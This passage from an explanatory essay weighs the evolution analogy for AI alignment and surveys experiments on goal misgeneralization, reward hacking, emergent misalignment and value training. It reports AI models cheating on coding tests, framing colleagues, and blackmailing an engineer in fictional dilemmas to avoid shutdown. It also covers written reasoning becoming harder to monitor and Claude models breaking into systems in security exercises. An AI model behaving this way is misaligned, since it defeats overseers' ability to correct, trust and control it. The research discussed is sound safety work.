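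One commenter replies that without symbolic language, none of those channels could carry much general knowledge. That seems right, but it changes Pope's explanation. By his arithmetic, a species that preserved even one millionth of its learning would still advance over a thousand times faster than its genes. Another commenter notes that Neanderthal stone tools made half a million years apart are functionally identical, although Neanderthals must have taught each other to make them. So rapid progress probably also required later generations to be able to improve the knowledge passed down to them.

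Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects to the claim that evolution provides *no* evidence. He says that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, it would have been crazy not to find that reassuring, so the opposite outcome must be at least slightly worrying. This reasoning is sound as a matter of probability, but it doesn't establish how worrying the outcome is. The better Pope's mechanism explains the human case, the less worrying that case should be.

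Mowshowitz also finds Pope's conditions for a repeat needlessly strict. He thinks an inner learner could arise without anyone intending it, and that it would only have to be better than the outer process at the relevant work, not a billion times more heavily optimized. He thinks Pope's two routes also resemble culture, since AIs that improve AI research are doing something like what people do when they work out how to teach others. If AIs matched human researchers and many copies ran at high speed, he would expect progress to speed up by orders of magnitude. Here the two disagree about how strong a feedback loop in AI research would be, and measurements of AI research seem more useful than prehistory for answering that question.

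### A designer instead of evolution

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed lessons. He replaces evolution with a fictional demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it, and then leaves until 2025. Ev stands for AI programmers and a human lifetime stands for AI training, which is the comparison Pope asked for.

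Ev is still surprised when she returns. People take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and Adderall because they dislike the attention system she gave them. She gave them a drive to explore so that they would learn about their surroundings, but they satisfy it indoors with video games. Their brains have hardly changed, so the surprises come from options that people created for themselves.

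The ice cream example still has some force. Pope is right that modern people are the result of a new training run, but people produced the data for that run through their own inventions. An AI that keeps learning and inventing could also produce its own training data, and its programmers would not have checked that data or the rewards that came with it.

Byrnes considers a reply he attributes to Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, that Ev should be fairly content because humanity has not gone extinct and most people still want children. He answers that this depends on what Ev wanted. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might be pleased or horrified, depending on her goal, and either goal would have led her to the same design. Programmers face a similar difficulty, because a design that works in testing doesn't show which outcomes they would accept.

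Ev left people alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can inspect and correct their AIs. This difference is why Byrnes gives so much weight to how independently AIs will work. In 2025 he thought publicly available models did not yet judge and build on ideas by themselves to any significant degree.

He also criticizes Pope for treating new data as the limit on what an AI working alone could learn. He says that some scientists make far more progress than others from the same measurements, and that many useful results are in published papers that nobody has analysed properly. Counting an AI's experiments would therefore be a poor way to tell how far it had moved beyond human knowledge. People supervising the AI could lose track of its options even if they saw no burst of data gathering.

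### What Yudkowsky and Pope said to each other

Pope wrote his March post in reply to Yudkowsky's appearance on the podcast Bankless. Yudkowsky commented that the post was "kinda long" and asked which part Pope considered strongest, in case he had time to test one part against a counterargument. He also wondered why Pope had responded to a simplified podcast rather than to his more detailed writing.

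Pope said his strongest section was the one on self-improvement, where he was "pretty sure" that Yudkowsky was simply wrong. But he was most interested in a response to the sections on evolution.

Yudkowsky and Pope disagreed about self-improvement. On the podcast, Yudkowsky had said that people get smarter over their lives but current AI does not get smarter as it runs. Pope objected that models do get smarter during training. Yudkowsky replied, in words that Pope later added to the post, "You straightforwardly completely misunderstood what I was trying to say". He had meant that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs the finished model. Pope admitted that this reading had not occurred to him, but he maintained that the corrected argument was also wrong, because developers can build systems that learn while running. For example, DeepMind could have made its Go program AlphaGo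 Zero update during games as well as after them. Pope regarded current AI's weakness at such learning as a difference of degree.

Yudkowsky did not respond to the evolution sections in that exchange. In another comment, he invited critics to choose an item from his list of lethalities. Pope pointed to his own earlier post on item 16, which uses the evolution analogy, and noted that in seven months it had attracted less than 5% as many comments as the new post had in a day.

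Yudkowsky and Pope's misunderstanding bears more directly on the evolution question than either of them noted. Yudkowsky compares a human lifetime to one run of a trained model, so evolution corresponds to training, whereas Pope compares a lifetime to training itself. Most of their disagreement about ice cream follows from that choice. Neither comparison fits well, because human brains keep changing throughout life, while a standard language model's weights are fixed once training ends.

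### The 2025 book and selective breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the analogy in "You Don't Get What You Train For", chapter 4 of their book. The supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts without any plan to survive the winter. Such a plan would require a sophisticated brain, and the squirrels' ancestors had to get through winter before they had one. For the same reason, evolution gave people a taste for sugar before they understood nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to take similar shortcuts, and they say AI developers are in the position of natural selection rather than an engineer.

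The squirrel example is open to Pope's objection about concepts, because a language model is trained on text about nutrition and about helping people before anyone rewards it. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this objection when they return to ratings. They argue that a model that has the concept of helping people could still learn to win their approval instead, and they cite chatbots that flattered users to the point of encouraging psychosis. This argument is better than the squirrel example, and it does not depend on evolution.

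*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* acknowledges that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but argues that the difference makes friendly AI less likely. It notes that evolution had to fit everything it learned into about 750 megabytes of DNA. That left no room for a complete guide to lying, so making people really care about their friends was a simple way to make them seem friendly. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly and can store many patterns of friendly conversation without making the AI friendly. Pope concludes from the same difference that trainers have more control than evolution did. He also doubts that evolution favours simple solutions more strongly than gradient descent does, since gradient descent has a strong preference for them too.

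Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had proposed animal breeding as a better analogy for AI training than evolution, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely do both across the present range of human behaviour. If the breeders were careful, this might continue to work until abilities were far beyond those of current humans. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that the traits evolution favours change with circumstances, while developers of an image classifier select for the same property throughout, so the classifier should be much more likely to do what they selected it for.

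The danger remains if people stop directing the breeding. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich discuss Dan Hendrycks's argument that AIs will undergo natural selection and acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. His argument is about competition among AIs rather than what one training run puts into one AI, but it describes what could happen if the breeders lost control.

A reader of the 2025 book complained that neither chapter 4 nor its supplements answered the breeding objection. A MIRI staff member replied with a personal view, which neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had reviewed, but described it as probably close to MIRI's position. The reply gave the example of tigers, which evolved to hide from prey that can't easily tell orange from green and ended up bright orange because no selection pressure acted on how they look to humans. Breeders of bulldogs and pugs got the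 shape they wanted along with breathing problems. The staff member argued that AI developers will similarly get what they select for, along with surprises in everything they don't measure, and expected more surprises in AI than in dogs because dog breeders start with a familiar animal.

The reader objected to one step in this argument, the suggestion that developers might end up with any of a great many different AIs that pass the same tests. Networks strongly favour simple functions, so these AIs are not equally likely. Separate training runs also produce similar results, and Pope had earlier cited a study in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks without retraining them. The staff member agreed that the preference for simplicity is real and gives some hope, but considered it too weak to solve the problem, because nobody knows which data would single out the intended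 values. The reader did not claim that anyone does, but the two still disagreed about whether developers could learn to predict what a given set of data will produce.

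## What experiments on trained models show

Soares and his critics disagree about whether experiments on present AI systems can settle much. In 2022 Soares wrote that a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions would be little evidence either way about the difficulty of alignment. He pointed out that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimp any more likely to give up its hunger drive once it understands genetic fitness. He expected AIs to keep improving on alignment tests until the sharp left turn, and he feared that this would give people a false sense of security. He said he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if he saw AIs pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He did not specify those levels, so nobody can say whether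 later models have passed them. He conceded that people who doubted him would probably go on doubting until it was too late.

Barnett and colleagues call the position unfalsifiable, because a theory of deep learning that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs can't be tested on existing systems. They also dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence. The supplement to the 2025 book lists six findings as signs of "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT flattering its users. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviors are rare and that people do all of them too. They say a coworker who brings in homemade cookies could be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

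The charge is partly right. Soares's view rules out an AI that becomes superintelligent under current methods and stays aligned, but by then the evidence would be no use to him or anyone else. Until then, he and his critics expect much of the same good behaviour. His first premise, that training an AI on an objective does not give it that objective, can still be tested on small networks, but testing his premise about reflection requires an AI that can reflect. Nobody at Anthropic chose blackmail, and for the question of controllable values, whether the trainers chose a bad motive matters more than whether it is human or alien.

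Pope made a more testable forecast in April 2023. He listed eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, and Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites texts and then trains on them. He also listed eleven recent capability advances, such as better ratios of training data to model size. He expected that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques, and that ordinary engineering could fix any problems that arose. He suggested that researchers test randomly chosen pairs from the 88 combinations. He made an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure, since a new architecture may have different circuits. He was also more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because he thinks models get their values mostly from data.

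Nearly all of his eleven advances make training cheaper, faster or more stable. None of them lets a model act on its own with tools, an ability that later turned out to matter.

### Two goals in one maze

In the earliest of these experiments, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained small networks to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. In the best-studied version, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right during training. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the network sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner, even though the reward had always been for reaching the cheese.

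Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied this network more closely under Turner's supervision in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent reached a fork between the cheese and the corner. The agent got the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances measured in each maze predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the length of the walk, so cheese that looks close seems to trigger the agent to pursue it. Shard theory predicts this kind of dependence on context.

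The researchers also found 11 channels, out of 128 in a middle layer, that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Changing a single activation value out of 32,768 could send the agent to a spot the researchers chose, though not to every spot. Subtracting a "cheese vector" from the network's activity made the agent seek cheese less, but adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more.

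Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the corner as a proxy drive that developed under a correct reward, which supports premise 1. Turner can reply that his team found the intended goal inside the network and used it to partly steer the network. Both readings are fair, but an improvement from 71% to 82% is modest, and partial steering is well short of control. The mazes were also a hard case by design. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces this kind of task to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who proposed it as a way to produce the wrong goal. Nothing in training distinguished going to the cheese from going to the corner, whereas the diamond curriculum would have penalized the agent for going to an empty corner. The experiment is only about installing a value, because the network never became more capable and could not examine its own motives.

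### Rewarding only good behaviour

Pope concluded from the ice cream example that trainers should not reward an AI for bad actions. Turner suspected that this might not be enough, and Azarbal and colleagues, whom he mentored, tested his suspicion in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with the tests its code had to pass, one of which was wrong. An honest solution would fail that test, while a dishonest one would include a special case to pass it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

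The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code. It cheated 28% of the time. They threw out every dishonest solution, using another model as judge and then checking by hand, which left 146 honest examples. Then they removed that instruction from the prompts, leaving only the problem, and trained the model on these examples.

After training, the model cheated more than before on new problems drawn from the same set. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, cheating fell. The reasoning that the model wrote before each honest solution probably explains the increase. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. Training had rewarded a habit of thinking about how to satisfy the tests along with the right answers.

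Training on the same examples raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. In every model, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues tried only this coding task and a multiple-choice version. They trained on selected examples instead of running reinforcement learning with a live reward, and they did not try training on the answers without the reasoning. They think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

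Turner commented on the post that the result was a win for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and he credited himself and Pope with that view. He added that his prediction had been less precise than the finding. One commenter objected that researchers had discussed AIs earning high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. Another pointed out that training obviously makes a written line of reasoning more likely, but might do so by strengthening a different hidden computation from the one that first produced the words. The experiment can't show which computation training strengthened.

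This result supports Turner's account of the mechanism but counts against Pope's advice. The trainers followed the advice perfectly as far as actions went, and the model still got worse. That supports premise 1, and it means trainers would have to judge an AI's reasons, which are harder to see than its answers. But trainers who know about the effect can try to use it. Azarbal has since described a method meant to produce the opposite effect, which generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains the model on them under a more permissive one.

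### From cheating to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders don't have access to those environments or models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used programming problems that a model could cheat on in three ways, such as ending the program early so that the tests appeared to pass. In one version, the researchers described the tricks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the tricks and left the tricks out of the prompt.

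In the first version, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but in the second only the two Olmo models did. Cheating spread unevenly to other behaviour. In the first version's worst runs, misalignment averaged between 4% and 6.4% across the tests. The second version's most extreme result came from an Olmo model that framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test. A second run that differed only in its random seed did so in 39%. The comparison between that model and one that had no chance to cheat was also unclear, because the comparison model had itself drifted towards misalignment. In two of the models, reading the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement, which Anthropic had not seen, so reward can't be the whole explanation for those models.

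MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that the framing of the task mattered. In inoculation prompting, the prompt gives the model permission to cheat, so that it might learn to cheat without becoming generally defiant. Golechha and colleagues tried six framings on one Olmo model, ranging from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to cheat under all six, soonest when the prompt asked for it. On two of the tests, misalignment was highest under the inoculating prompts, the opposite of the intended effect. But Golechha and colleagues agreed with a commenter that low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret.

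A shard theorist would expect training to strengthen whatever thoughts accompany cheating, and framing to change those thoughts. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect trainers who reward one thing to be surprised by behavior they don't measure. Neither view predicted which models would start falsely incriminating colleagues. This is a problem mainly for the hope of controllable values, because trainers who can't predict what rerunning their own recipe will produce aren't choosing the result. These runs again concern the installation of values, which in this case was accidental.

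### Teaching good values

Anthropic has also tried to install good values on purpose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up on tests in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations, then measured its average rate of misbehavior across dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

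| Training added | Size in tokens (word pieces) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger version of the set with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row shows the AI behaving well in a situation much like the test, but training on these examples barely helped. To get the examples with reasons, the researchers added an instruction about values while the model was answering and removed it before training. Azarbal and colleagues used the same technique, but here it served a good purpose. Although the advice data shows the user facing the dilemma and the AI only giving an opinion, it worked as well as the larger set with about a twenty-eighth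 of the text. It also did better on a broader audit of behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The first comparison is good evidence for premise 2. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in other audits, as we would expect if training doesn't change motives that fit the training cases. The advice data is evidence for Pope and Turner, since developers found by experiment which data produces values that carry over to new situations. It also bears on premise 3, because after the advice training, a model facing decommissioning considered blackmail, rejected it and concluded that the company was entitled to switch it off. Soares could still answer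 that OpenMind's staff saw similar behaviour before the sharp left turn.

Other details suggest that the values depend on context. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the dilemmas when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answers differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This would not surprise a shard theorist, but it should concern a trainer who wanted the values to hold everywhere.

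When Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, the three that had already been trained on constitutional documents kept their lead over the fourth. But the reinforcement rewarded harmlessness, which is consistent with the values in those documents. A harder test would reward behavior that conflicts with them. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

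Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who leads research at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious kind of training fails to carry over and that only some kinds succeed. But Anthropic had already been using the better methods for several model generations when Lindsey wrote, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem. Similarly, in OpenAI's study of alignment midtraining, the effect faded in more realistic tests.

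### Whether alignment methods have kept up with capability

Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, treats the two questions about values separately. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models pretty well aligned, and says he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a median person would want on reflection. He remains very worried about future models. Researchers can't yet run the experiment that would show whether he is right to worry, but they have seen several capability advances since Pope made his forecast.

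Kutasov and colleagues, for example, trace the blackmail cases mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat, which was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models could act with tools. The repair was as ordinary as Pope predicted. Even adding descriptions of tools that no task required made the safety training work better. But "ordinary engineering" is a vague phrase, and Anthropic made the repair after its models had already misbehaved in tests. If a model could do serious harm outside a test, Anthropic might not get the chance to repair it, as Yudkowsky warned.

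In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This favours Pope's view, but the increase in size is small compared with the change Soares has in mind, and the agents worked only on failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

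Some evidence also bears on the case that worried Pope more, in which AIs refine their own training data. The most important step in producing the advice data was having Claude rewrite its own answers to fit the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. However, this was a single round of rewriting that people designed and then checked, while Pope worried that small changes could build up over many rounds.

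Monitoring has held up less well. Developers look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring was not among Pope's eight techniques, but this safety method gets weaker as a direct result of models getting better. It would also be the natural way to check for the bad reasons that Azarbal and colleagues found behind good answers.

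After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises in 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also found that the biased reasoning involved had decreased from one production model to the next, and it thinks updated training is the likely cause. The training may well be improving the models' motives, but a good audit score is weak evidence that a model has a particular value. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going out of bounds.
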